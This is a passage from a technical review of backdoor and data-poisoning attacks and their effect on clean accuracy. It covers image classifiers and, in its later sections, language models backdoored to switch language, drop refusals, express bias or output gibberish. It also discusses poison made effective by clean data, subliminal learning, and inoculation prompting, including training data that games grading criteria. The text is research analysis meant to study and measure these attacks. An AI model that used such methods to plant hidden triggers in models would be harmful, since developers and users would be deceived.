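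Wu and colleagues also measured gradients during training with Blended, an attack that mixes a faint second image into each poisoned one. Triggered examples had larger gradients than clean ones, and their gradients were more similar in direction, especially early on. At a poison rate of 0.1%, however, there were too few triggered examples to dominate the updates. A network is said to forget a training example if it classifies the example according to its label after one pass but not after the next. When the poison rate and trigger strength were high enough, the network forgot triggered examples less often than clean ones. So once a network has learned a strong trigger, stopping somewhat later makes little difference to the attack.

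### Harm that appears late

When wrong labels come without a usable trigger, a network can fit them only by memorising details of individual images, which the linear model learns last. If training stops early, the network has memorised few wrong labels, and clean inputs that resemble the mislabelled images are mostly unaffected. Longer training lets it memorise more of them, so a training set that seems harmless after ten passes can reduce clean accuracy after a hundred. Stopping early cannot remove all the harm, though, because wrong labels weaken the training signal for useful features from the first step.

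The stopping point can change how much a strong trigger appears to improve clean accuracy. With a strong trigger, the network can fit the wrong labels within a few passes and has little left to memorise, whereas with a weak trigger it does most of the memorising later. Flynn and colleagues found that stronger triggers gave higher clean accuracy in a ResNet-18 after 50 passes. The difference might have been smaller after five.

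Li and colleagues cite a 2019 finding by Shen and Sanghavi that networks are more accurate on clean examples early in training. They note that the only backdoor attacks in that 2019 study were simple BadNets ones. The finding fits Wu and colleagues' exceptions, where the network was slow to learn the patch. But it compares how well networks fit different training examples, so it does not show how much clean accuracy a longer run would lose.

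When patterns cover the whole training set, the stopping point has a clear effect on clean accuracy, and that effect can be very large. In *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet-18 for 100 passes on each of 25 altered versions of CIFAR-10 and recorded the peak and final clean accuracy. The table shows six of the 25 versions.

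| Alteration of the training images | Peak clean accuracy | Final clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Error-maximising noise, 10 optimisation steps | 83.43% | 61.84% |
| Error-maximising noise, 250 optimisation steps | 57.30% | 8.15% |
| Random noise, one pattern per class | 66.58% | 11.64% |
| Error-minimising noise, one pattern per class | 33.22% | 19.19% |
| Four coloured regions, one pattern per class | 24.51% | 11.45% |
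| Slight change of colours | 87.09% | 86.93% |

With the 250-step noise, stopping after the eighth pass would have given a network about seven times as accurate as the final one. Patterns the network learned faster generally led to lower peak accuracy, presumably because it had less time to learn useful features first. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose each peak using the test set, which inflates it somewhat but can't explain a 49-point gap.

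All the labels in these experiments were correct, so the clean accuracy lost late in training comes from reliance on the pattern and not from memorised wrong labels. In an ordinary backdoor attack, most training images have no trigger, so stopping late should reduce clean accuracy much less.

### Regularisation strength and training length

Regularisation can prevent a model from learning the trigger at all. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor learning curves*, studied this by introducing the poison gradually. They trained classifiers to minimise

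$$L(D,w)+\beta\,L(P,w)+\lambda\,\Omega(w),$$

where $D$ is the clean training set, $P$ the set of poisoned examples, $w$ the weights and $\Omega$ a penalty on large weights. The number λ sets the strength of the regularisation. At β = 0 the poisoned examples have no influence, and at β = 1 they count as much as clean ones.

A backdoor learning curve shows how the loss on triggered test inputs falls as β rises. A steep fall near β = 0 means the classifier learns the backdoor easily. Strong regularisation flattened the curve, while higher poison rates and larger triggers made it steeper. Linear classifiers needed larger weights to learn the backdoor, and strong regularisation penalises large weights heavily.

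Cinà and colleagues found a range of settings in which clean accuracy is high but the backdoor fails. They used pairs of classes from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class selection from ImageNet, mostly with 10% poison. The range was narrower with larger or more visible triggers. (One sentence of the paper places this range at weak regularisation for linear classifiers, which contradicts its other results.)

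In the preprint *Backdoor Learning Curves* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2021), clean accuracy seemed to depend little on regularisation. It stayed above 90% for linear classifiers as λ ranged from 0.001 to 10,000, and only one setting of a more flexible classifier fell below that level, at 75%. However, "above 90%" leaves room for differences of several points, much larger than the typical effect of a backdoor.

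Unchanged clean accuracy may therefore mean that the model never learned the trigger, and checking this requires the attack success rate. If λ is tuned separately for the poisoned and unpoisoned training sets, the two classifiers can end up with different values of λ, and their accuracies then differ partly for that reason.

Cinà and colleagues treat the number of training passes as another way to control a model's complexity. They trained two pretrained networks further on all ten Imagenette classes, for either 10 or 50 passes. Each cell of the table gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate.

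| Network and poison rate | 10 passes | 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 5% | 95.88% / 41.63% | 97.37% / 52.56% |
| ResNet-18, 15% | 95.68% / 88.04% | 97.20% / 88.93% |
| ResNet-50, 5% | 97.81% / 71.97% | 98.81% / 80.67% |
| ResNet-50, 15% | 98.26% / 94.40% | 98.90% / 95.09% |

Training for 50 passes over the data instead of 10 raised clean accuracy by 0.64 to 1.52 percentage points. Tripling the poison rate changed clean accuracy by at most 0.45 points, and ResNet-50's accuracy rose. The table includes no unpoisoned networks. It also doesn't report variation between runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Still, if poisoned networks were trained for 10 passes and unpoisoned ones for 50, the poisoned networks would appear about a point less accurate even if the poison had no effect.

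### Validation sets that contain poison

One way for training lengths to diverge is through the validation set. Someone who trains on a poisoned collection usually sets aside part of the same collection for validation, so 5% of the validation examples may carry the trigger and the target label. Validation accuracy is then

$$0.95\times\text{clean accuracy}+0.05\times\text{attack success rate}.$$

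Suppose a network has a clean accuracy of 93.5% and an attack success rate of 60% after 20 passes through the training data. After 40 passes, its clean accuracy is 93.2% and its attack success rate is 99%. The earlier checkpoint (saved version of the network) scores higher on a clean validation set, but on a poisoned validation set it scores 91.8% and the later one scores 93.5%. Early stopping based on the poisoned set therefore keeps the later checkpoint, which lowers clean accuracy by 0.3 points.

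This effect occurs only if the attack success rate is still rising after clean accuracy has levelled off. For most of the attacks that Li and colleagues tested, the network fitted the triggered examples within two passes through the training data. The poisoned validation examples then add nearly the same amount to every later score, so they hardly affect which checkpoint is chosen. The effect is more likely when the trigger is a small patch that random image changes can cut off, or when the poison rate is very low.

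Poisoned validation examples affect validation loss more than validation accuracy. For example, the validation set might contain a 7 with the trigger and the label 0. As a network that has not learned the trigger becomes more confident that the image is a 7, the probability it gives to 0 might fall from 0.01 to 0.001, which raises the loss on that example from 4.6 to 6.9. If this happens on 5% of the validation examples, the average loss rises by about 0.12, which can outweigh the improvement on clean examples and end training too early. Poison in the validation set can therefore lengthen or shorten training.

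This shift may occur with an ordinary backdoor, but I know of no measurement of it. The danger is clearer when patterns cover whole classes. Kim and Sandoval-Segura's networks scored between 86% and 100% on test images that carried the pattern of their own class. A validation set taken from the same altered data would give similar scores, so early stopping would tend to keep a network that relies on the pattern. Early stopping protects against such data only if the validation images are clean.

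### Picking the best checkpoint

Even a clean validation set can create a difference if one set of networks has more checkpoints to choose from. Suppose training has levelled off, so that $n$ checkpoints all have the same true accuracy, but each measured accuracy contains independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The highest measured accuracy is then expected to exceed the true one by

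$$\sigma\,c_n,\qquad c_n=n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx,$$

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. The factor $c_n$ is 1.16 for 5 checkpoints, 1.54 for 10 and 1.87 for 20. With noise of 0.2 percentage points, the expected gain is 0.23 points for 5 checkpoints, 0.31 for 10 and 0.37 for 20.

If unpoisoned networks stop with 5 checkpoints on the plateau and poisoned ones continue to 20, the poisoned networks will seem 0.14 points better. Running more seeds reduces the random error but not this bias, so the difference looks more convincing. With a spread of 0.3 points between runs and 100 runs of each kind, the 0.14-point difference is more than three standard errors.

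Using the same number of checkpoints for each run does not always solve the problem, because picking the best checkpoint raises measured accuracy more when accuracy is noisier. With 10 checkpoints, the expected gain is 0.31 points if the noise is 0.2 points, and 0.46 points if the noise is 0.3. If poison made accuracy fluctuate more from pass to pass, the best checkpoint would look better even though the average checkpoint was no better.

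Real checkpoints are not independent, because neighbouring ones have similar weights and make many of the same mistakes on the same test images. If the errors in any two checkpoints' scores have correlation ρ, we can split each error into a part shared by all the checkpoints and a part specific to that checkpoint. The shared part shifts every score equally, so which checkpoint scores highest depends only on the specific parts, which have standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$. The table gives the expected gain in percentage points for σ = 0.2.

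| Correlation between checkpoints | 5 checkpoints | 10 checkpoints | 20 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

When the correlation between checkpoints is 0.9, going from 5 to 20 checkpoints adds only about 0.04 points. Neighbouring checkpoints are usually the most correlated, so saving the network twice as often adds less than training for twice as long. Correlation is also high late in training if the learning rate has become very small, because the weights then barely change.

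These figures apply when the same images are used both to choose the checkpoint and to report its accuracy. With separate validation and test sets, real differences between checkpoints carry over to the test result, but luck on the validation images does not. If half of the variance in validation scores comes from real differences, choosing the best of 10 checkpoints raises the expected test accuracy by 0.15 points instead of 0.31. This improvement over the average checkpoint is real, but it comes from having more checkpoints to choose from, not from the poison.

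Three of Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' alterations give a rough check on the size of these gains. They changed the colours or shapes in the images and did relatively little harm, leaving final accuracy at 80% or above. The best of the 100 checkpoints beat the last by 0.16, 0.45 and 0.31 points. With noise of 0.2 points, the formula predicts a gap of about 0.50 points if the checkpoints are independent and 0.25 if their correlation is 0.75. Some of the observed gap may be a real decline late in training, but the gap is about as large as many reported effects of a backdoor on clean accuracy.

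### The number of updates

Adding poisoned examples to a training set increases the number of updates in each pass. With 50,000 images in batches of 128, one pass takes 391 updates. If an attacker keeps all the originals and adds enough triggered copies to reach a poison rate of 5%, the set has about 52,630 images and a pass takes 412 updates. After 100 passes, the poisoned network has had about 2,100 extra updates. Stopping both networks after the same number of updates avoids this, but the poisoned network then trains on each clean image only 95 times instead of 100. Replacing images instead of adding them keeps the number of updates equal but removes clean examples.

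Training with 5% more updates probably has a tiny effect on clean accuracy. In Cinà and colleagues' results, five times as many passes raised it by at most 1.52 points. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of training length, 5% more training would add less than 0.05 points, which is too small to explain most reported differences. The effect could be larger if training stops while accuracy is still rising steeply.

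Networks trained for the same number of updates can also differ in how well they have fitted their clean data. Wu and colleagues measured the accuracy of poisoned networks on a clean sample of 5% of the training set. In one comparison, accuracy was 99% at a poison rate of 5% but only 92% at 10%. A result from a single stopping point doesn't show whether the more heavily poisoned network needed longer to fit its clean data or would never have fitted them as well.

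### Learning rates that depend on validation loss

Many training programs lower the learning rate when validation loss stops improving. Suppose the rule divides the rate by ten after five passes without improvement, and two runs level off at pass 30. In the first, the loss doesn't improve again, and the rate drops after pass 35. In the second, the loss improves by a trivial amount at pass 34, which restarts the count, and the rate drops after pass 39. For four passes, the runs' learning rates differ by a factor of ten. If both runs end at the same pass, the second also trains for fewer passes at the lower rate.

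Changing the training data can easily cause such a small difference in validation loss. Random delays should mostly average out over many seeds. But a bias remains if poison consistently makes the loss level off earlier or later, or if the validation set contains poison.

*Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate* (2019) shows how much the learning rate can affect accuracy. In one experiment, 40,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images carried an added patch. One network started with a learning rate of 0.1, lowered to 0.004 at the 30th pass, and another trained at 0.004 throughout. The paper attributes their difference in accuracy to the order in which they learned the patches and the images. Networks trained on only 10,000 clean images also differed, reaching 76% accuracy with the high initial rate and 65% with the low one.

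Those two schedules differ far more than two runs whose learning rates drop four passes apart, so the result does not show that such small delays noticeably change clean accuracy. Such delays also cannot explain the results of Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, or those of Li and colleagues for undefended networks, because both groups lowered the learning rate after fixed numbers of passes.

### Batch normalisation

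Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers. During training, these layers subtract each channel's mean over the current batch and divide by its standard deviation, where a channel is the output of one filter. They also keep running averages of both statistics to use at test time. Triggered images contribute to these averages, so they can affect how the network processes clean test images.

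A channel that responds to the trigger might have an output with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean images, which the trigger raises by 10. If a share ε of the images are triggered, the overall mean is $10\varepsilon$ and the variance is $1+100\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$. At a poison rate of 5%, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 2.4. Normalisation then reduces the standard deviation of the clean images to 0.42, so differences between them shrink by more than half.

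This need not reduce clean accuracy, because the same compression happens during training and later layers can learn larger weights to compensate. A mismatch between training and testing is more likely at low poison rates. At ε = 0.5%, about half of all batches of 128 contain no triggered image, and their standard deviation in this channel is about 1. The running average used at test time corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.22, so the channel's normalised activations for clean images are about 18% smaller at test time than in training batches without a trigger. This could change some predictions if the channel also helps to recognise ordinary objects.

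Wu and colleagues tested two defences, EP and BNP, that remove neurons whose outputs in these layers are distributed differently on clean and triggered images. The defences worked well against some attacks and poorly against others. This shows that the difference in outputs can be large enough to detect, but not that it changes clean accuracy, so batch normalisation is still only a possible cause. To test it, one could recalculate a poisoned network's running averages on clean images, without changing its weights, and compare its clean accuracy before and after.

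### When extra poison makes no difference

The training procedure may have affected Li and colleagues' own accuracies. The table shows the clean accuracy of their undefended networks on CIFAR-10 for four dirty-label attacks. The unpoisoned network scored 89.12%.

| Attack | 1% poison | 10% poison | 50% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 85.56% | 85.43% | 75.31% |
| Trojan | 83.46% | 82.14% | 70.44% |
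| Blend | 83.32% | 84.51% | 69.49% |
| Dynamic | 82.15% | 83.88% | 66.15% |

Average accuracy appears to fall by 5.5 points when 1% of the data is poisoned, then rises by only 0.4 points when the poison is increased tenfold. Abad and colleagues found that the damage from a backdoor can grow less than proportionally with the poison rate, but the losses they measured at 1% were never much more than 1.5 points. A loss of 5.5 points followed by no further loss suggests that the poisoned and unpoisoned networks differed in something besides the poison.

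Data augmentation is a plausible cause of the gap. Li and colleagues trained the undefended poisoned networks without random crops, flips or blanked-out squares, because these augmentations weaken the backdoor. If they used augmentation for the unpoisoned network, as is usual on CIFAR-10, much of the gap could come from that difference.

Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. They took the BadNets training set with 10% poison, discarded the 20% of examples that looked most suspicious, and trained a new network from scratch. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 11.21%, but clean accuracy rose only from 85.43% to 86.02%. Most of the gap in clean accuracy between the new network and the unpoisoned one remained after the backdoor was gone. The new network was trained on a fifth less data, which would account for some of the remaining gap.

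Augmentation also complicates the comparison between defended and undefended networks. Li and colleagues' defence used it for 60 of the 100 passes. Under one clean-label attack, the defended network's clean accuracy was 89.03%, compared with 83.43% for the undefended one. Some of that improvement may come from augmentation rather than from removing the backdoor.

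## Language models: when the trained behaviour spreads beyond the trigger

A poisoned language model can produce any text, not just a wrong class label as an image classifier would. The attacker usually wants to train the model to do something, such as answer in German or comply with harmful requests, only when the prompt contains the trigger. Clean performance therefore consists of benchmark accuracy, which is the share of test questions without a trigger that the model answers correctly, and how often the trained behaviour appears when the trigger is absent.

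A model's accuracy on clean inputs may not reflect how often it shows the trained behaviour without the trigger. For example, a model that answers 10% of untriggered English questions in German may still answer every multiple-choice question correctly. Arithmetic may also get worse in a model that never responds in German without the trigger.

Whether the behaviour spreads depends on which feature of the poisoned examples the model links it to. Suppose every poisoned example is a request from a user called Michael to continue a list of numbers. The model could link the behaviour to the name Michael, to number lists, or to prompts in general. All three links fit the poisoned examples equally well, but only the link to the name leaves other users' prompts unaffected.

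### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models from scratch to find out how much poisoned data a backdoor needs. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and each was trained on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. For each of the eight combinations of model size and text amount, they tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents with three seeds each, for a total of 72 models.

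Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. The measure of success was perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, and an increase of 50 already meant visibly degraded text. With 100, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share.

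The three seeds show how reliably the backdoor forms, but Souly and colleagues give no benchmark scores for these 72 models, so we can't tell how much it lowers accuracy on clean inputs. Any loss is probably tiny. If a poison rate of 1% lowered accuracy by half a point and the loss were proportional to the rate, a rate of 0.00016% would lower it by less than a ten-thousandth of a point.

The researchers did run benchmarks in a smaller experiment with Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose developers published its intermediate checkpoints. The trigger was a phrase of three Latin-looking words, and the text after it switched from English to German. Starting from a checkpoint near the end of training, the researchers trained the model on five batches of poisoned text and then on 995 clean batches. Across eight benchmarks, changes in accuracy ranged from −1.0 to +0.6 percentage points, with an average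 of −0.04. The largest change was a 1.0-point drop on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, where the researchers' own score for the unpoisoned model was 1.5 points above the published one. The comparison shows no sign of harm, but it covers only one poisoned model and couldn't detect a loss of a few tenths of a point.

The poisoned Pythia models sometimes switched to German after phrases that resembled the trigger, though not on ordinary prompts, so they had evidently learned a broader trigger than intended. Further clean training soon stopped most of these false activations, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly. The benchmarks were run after the 995 clean batches, so they measured models that had already had time to recover.

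### Benchmark scores after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a small dataset, can change benchmark scores a lot even without poison. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained the trigger. They compared one poisoned model with the original and with a model fine-tuned without poison, using 100 questions per test. One test, XSTest, consists of harmless questions that look harmful, so a refusal is a mistake.

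| Test | Original model | Fine-tuned without poison | Fine-tuned with 10% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, correct | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| ARC-Challenge, correct | 84% | 41% | 54% |
| PIQA, correct | 76% | 58% | 69% |
| XSTest, refused | 6% | 29% | 39% |

Poisoned models scored 11 to 25 points higher in accuracy than models fine-tuned on clean data. A gain of 25 points is nearly four standard errors for tests of this size, so luck with the questions is an unlikely explanation. Answer format is a more likely one. The fine-tuning data contained only free-form answers, and afterwards the models had trouble replying with the letter of the chosen option, which the scoring required. Souly and colleagues attribute part of the drop from the original model's accuracy to this, and suggest that the poisoned model did better because its training data were more varied. They paired every poisoned request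 with a harmful request that the model should refuse, so the poisoned set contained both triggers and refusals. The clean set apparently had neither, so the difference in accuracy can't be attributed to the trigger.

The choice of baseline matters just as much in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), in which Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-chat to express a bias about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. Poisoned examples made up between 5% and 100% of the fine-tuning data. Some attacks used particular words as the trigger, and others used the topic itself. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, generally stayed within 5 percentage points of the original model's 46%, with one training method as a possible exception. It declined only slightly as the poison rate rose.

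Five points is a wide margin, because it is almost a quarter of the model's score above the 25% expected from guessing among MMLU's four options. The comparison is also with the original chat model rather than a copy fine-tuned on clean data, so any loss includes the ordinary effects of fine-tuning. One attack, which used responses written by GPT-4, matched the original score on average. Das and colleagues credit the quality of those responses. If they are right, the source of the training text can matter more than the amount of poison in it.

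In a post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues compared backdoored models with models fine-tuned on clean data, which is the more suitable baseline. The backdoors either removed refusals or steered the sentiment of the answers. The differences in score were mostly around zero on WinoGrande, HellaSwag and ARC, which test common sense and school science, but ranged from about −7.5 to +10 points on TruthfulQA.

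Noise could account for part of that range. If the test used all 817 TruthfulQA questions and the models got about half of them right, the difference between two models would have a standard error of up to 2.5 points. Among 24 comparisons (six models with four backdoors each, for example), the largest difference in each direction would typically be about 5 points. Seeds add further variation, but the post does not report how much. If changing the seed shifted each model's score by a standard deviation of 2 points, the largest differences would typically be about 7 points, which is close to the largest loss but smaller than the largest gain. But the same models' scores on the other benchmarks hardly changed, so this extra variation would have to be specific to TruthfulQA.

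Answer style could have an effect specific to TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions. A model can lose points by going along with a question's premise, so fine-tuning that makes it slightly more agreeable or more cautious could change its score without changing what it knows. The score could rise or fall, depending on how the model answered before. Hughes and colleagues conclude that these simple fine-tuning methods do not confine the change in behaviour to triggered prompts. Their figures are compatible with that conclusion, but distinguishing such a spread from noise would require several clean and several poisoned fine-tunes of the same model.

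### Poison that works only when diluted

Clean data normally weakens poison or makes no difference to it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which a backdoor forms only after clean data is added to the poison. They instructed Qwen3-8B, an open language model, to answer only in German, then had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They filtered the replies to ensure they contained only numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on them without the German instruction. Earlier work had shown that a model can pick up another model's habits from such apparently unrelated output, an effect known as subliminal learning.

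After training on the 5,000 lists alone, the copy never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then trained another copy on the same lists mixed with 100,000 clean ones, which the original model had written for users with other names or no name. This copy answered in German for 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and for none of the others. Extra training steps don't explain the difference, because the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone still produced no German answers. Even training on 100,000 poisoned lists without clean ones produced German answers at most 4% of the time, about as often for unfamiliar names as for Michael.

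The next table gives the rates in four experiments. The last column refers to models trained on the mixture.

| Behaviour | Poison only, with trigger | Poison and clean data, with trigger | Poison and clean data, without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% | 0% |
| Answers in a 19th-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% | at most 6.1% |
| Gives harmful or hostile answers | 6.7% | 15.7% | 4.5% |
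| Classifies the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% | at most 0.3% |

In the persona experiment, the poison was 600 requests from Michael for the name of a bird, answered with names that went out of use after the 1830s. The clean data were 20,000 similar requests from other users, answered with names still in use. The 71.9% figure is probably too high, because another language model did the scoring. The researchers checked 220 responses from a different student model, Gemma-3-4b, that the scoring model had marked as 19th-century, and found a coherent persona in only 55.5%. The rise from 8.1% is still far too large to be a scoring error.

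The digit experiment shows how this behaviour can lower clean accuracy. Clarke and colleagues took a small network that read MNIST digits with about 97% accuracy and fine-tuned it on 500 digits from 0 to 4 with a white corner patch and the label 7, together with correctly labelled digits 5, 6, 8 and 9. The network learned to apply the label 7 even without the patch, and classified 83.5% of clean digits from 0 to 4 as 7. Those digits are about half of the test set, so overall clean accuracy must have fallen by about 40 points.

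Adding 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 removed this error on clean inputs. It also strengthened the backdoor by extending the patch's effect to the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9, which had never carried the patch in training. An ordinary dirty-label attack includes such clean data from the start, because most training images of each source class have no trigger and keep their correct label.

### A regression with two explanations

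Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression on two input features, one for the task and one for the trigger. A poisoned example contains both features, and a clean example contains only the task. Let $b_{\text{task}}$ and $b_{\text{trig}}$ be how much of the trained behaviour the model attributes to each feature, where 1 is the full behaviour. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, training minimises (leaving out random noise)

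$$n_p\,(1-b_{\text{task}}-b_{\text{trig}})^2+q\,n_c\,b_{\text{task}}^2+a\,b_{\text{task}}^2+c\,b_{\text{trig}}^2 .$$

The first term is small when the two features together produce the behaviour on poisoned examples. The second penalises the behaviour on clean examples, where $q$ runs from 0 for unrelated tasks to 1 for identical tasks. The last two terms are the regularisation, which penalises a strong feature less because it needs only a small weight to change the output. The task is the stronger feature because it shapes the whole example, while the trigger is a single name, so $a$ is much smaller than $c$.

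Setting both derivatives to zero gives

$$n_p\,(1-b_{\text{task}}-b_{\text{trig}})=(a+q\,n_c)\,b_{\text{task}}=c\,b_{\text{trig}},$$

and solving for the trigger's share gives

$$b_{\text{trig}}=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+q\,n_c)} .$$

The table shows both shares for 5,000 poisoned examples and $q=1$, with the values that Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration, $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$.

| Clean examples | 0 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
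|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributed to the task | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Attributed to the trigger | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.76 |

Without clean data, training links the behaviour almost entirely to the task. Questions such as "How are you today?" contain no number lists, so the behaviour doesn't appear in the test and the poison looks harmless. Adding clean examples of the same task penalises the behaviour when the trigger is absent, so training links it to the trigger instead.

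With unlimited clean data, the trigger's share approaches $1/(1+c/n_p)$, which depends only on the number of poisoned examples. This would fit the near-constant count that Souly and colleagues found. A pretraining corpus always contains vast amounts of text without the trigger, so the contrast between text with and without it is already complete, and more clean text adds nothing. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning sets also contained this contrast, with one refused harmful request for every poisoned one. The match is only qualitative, because the regression doesn't show how $c$ changes with model size.

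Measurements inside the network offer some support. Clarke and colleagues measured how fine-tuning shifted the internal representation of chat prompts, and compared this with the shift produced by an explicit instruction to answer in German, which has a length of 736 units. In a student trained only on poisoned lists, the representation moved 100 units in the German direction for prompts with Michael and 51 for prompts without him. It therefore shifted slightly toward German on all prompts, but too little to affect the student's answers. In a student trained on the mixture, the representation moved 600 units in the German direction for Michael, while the shift for other names was almost perpendicular to that direction. Each result comes from a single student.

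The regression also fails in several places. It predicts that the most effective poison rate is 50% when the clean and poisoned tasks are identical, and lower when they differ. In the German experiment with 30,000 examples, the peak was at about 30%, which requires $q\approx0.18$. In the persona experiment, the best rates were 15% or lower, which requires $q$ of about 0.03 or less, although the clean prompts contained the same requests as the poisoned ones. The regression also predicts that no amount of poison works without clean examples. Yet Gemma-3-4b, trained on 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, reached German rates of 60 to 86% for Michael at its best point in training, and 0% for other names.

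### Which clean data creates the contrast

The backdoor needs a feature that separates the poisoned prompts from the clean ones. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all examples in nine versions of the German experiment, the German rate fell to 0% in every version, including those where it had exceeded 90% with the names.

The rates are highest when the clean data closely resembles the poison. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers reduced the German rate to 0%. In the persona experiment, 4,800 clean examples with the modern names of the same birds gave a rate of 60.1%, compared with 39.8% for old names still in use and almost zero for general instructions. In the digit experiment, adding more correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s lowered the rate from 9.8% to 6.2%, so a larger training set was not enough by itself to raise the rate.

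The harmful-answer experiment was less strict. With the trigger, the rate of harmful answers was 15.7% when the poison was combined with matching clean data, 9.7% with general instructions and 6.0% with mathematics problems, compared with 6.7% for poison alone. The researchers chose the best of five checkpoints for each run, which raises the rates slightly. For models trained only on clean data, the chosen checkpoints scored 5.4%, against 4.3% for the untrained model. Choosing checkpoints this way can't explain the gap between 15.7% and 6.7%, but the smaller differences are less certain.

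Adding clean data doesn't remove the need for a minimum amount of poison. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned lists gave a German rate of 0%, 500 gave 18% and 1,500 gave 70%. The threshold seemed to depend on how often poison appeared in a batch. With 500 poisoned lists, all nine runs with batches of 16, 32 or 64 examples stayed at 0%, although they took more training steps than runs with larger batches. At a batch size of 256, with slightly more than one poisoned list per batch on average, the three runs reached 24%, 2% and 24%. Too much clean data can therefore weaken a backdoor again by making poisoned lists too rare in each batch.

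### Inoculation prompting

Developers can also use the link between a trigger and unwanted behaviour to help stop the behaviour from spreading. Tan and colleagues and, separately, Wichers and colleagues proposed this method, called inoculation prompting, in 2025. A developer who has to train on examples of unwanted behaviour adds an instruction asking for that behaviour during training, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. The aim is for the model to learn to behave badly only when told to.

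Clarke and colleagues tested the method on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice. Training on such examples tends to make a model give harmful answers on other subjects too. The model gave harmful answers 4.8% of the time before this training and 54.0% after it. When the training examples included the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", the rate was 53.4% with the instruction present at testing and 11.3% without it, so the method prevented most of the increase when the instruction was absent. The protection was weaker when the training examples rotated through the instruction and fifteen paraphrases of it, with a rate of 24.2%, and it disappeared at a much higher learning rate.

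Clean data can provide most of this protection without an instruction. At the higher learning rate, training on 1,500 risky examples alone led to harmful answers 19 to 25% of the time, and adding 30,000 ordinary examples reduced this to between 3.4 and 6.4%. When training included both the instruction and the clean data, the rate was about the same (3.3 to 5.4%) on prompts without the instruction, but 49 to 54% on prompts with it. A meaningless tag, "Deployment: mk-2f", had a similar effect when training used 6,000 risky examples and the same clean data. The rate was 39 to 44% with the tag and at most 3.6% without it.

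The instruction can therefore become a trigger, and the behaviour can spread to similar prompts. The harmful-answer experiment in the earlier table shows this with a milder instruction that told the model its only goal was to pass a grading script. The poisoned examples contained answers that gamed the stated grading criteria, while the clean examples contained normal answers under an ordinary system prompt. When 20% of the training examples were poisoned, the model gave harmful answers 9.5% of the time under a new, similarly worded instruction that did not mention grading, compared with 5.0% for the untrained model.

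Inoculation resembles the effect of a strong trigger on wrong labels in Flynn and colleagues' linear theory. In both cases, training can fit the bad examples through an added feature, so the model's treatment of everything else needs to change less. The regression quantifies part of this comparison, because the penalty $c$ is inversely proportional to the square of the trigger's strength. With 5,000 poisoned examples, no clean ones and $a=50$, the trigger's share rises from 3% at $c=1{,}500$ to 91% at $c=5$, where the trigger is about 17 times as strong. An instruction that fills the whole system prompt is plausibly a much stronger feature than a name, which may be why inoculation can work without clean data.

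The comparison with real language models is only an analogy. An image classifier has no learned response to a white square before training, whereas a chat model can already interpret a request to be malicious and may need to change very little to follow it. Nobody has measured the strength of an instruction on a scale like α, so there is no curve of clean performance against strength like the one for images. The linear theory predicts a classifier's accuracy on clean inputs, while Clarke and colleagues counted harmful answers and did not test whether inoculation also preserves benchmark accuracy.

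## Experiments that tell the causes apart

Poisoning changes labels, adds a pattern and removes clean examples from the training set, so comparing a poisoned model with an unpoisoned one measures the combined effect of all three changes. An experimenter can separate their effects by making each change alone. The training runs on each version of the training set then form a control arm, which differs from another arm in one known respect.

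### Six arms

Suppose the training set is CIFAR-10, with 5,000 images in each of ten classes. The experimenter draws 2,500 images at random from the nine non-target classes, for a poison rate of 5%, and uses the same images in every arm.

| Arm | Trigger on the 2,500 images | Their labels |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | No | Correct |
| Removal | Images left out | None |
| Flipped labels | No | Target class |
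| Trigger only | Yes | Correct |
| Random labels | Yes | A random wrong class for each image |
| Full poisoning | Yes | Target class |

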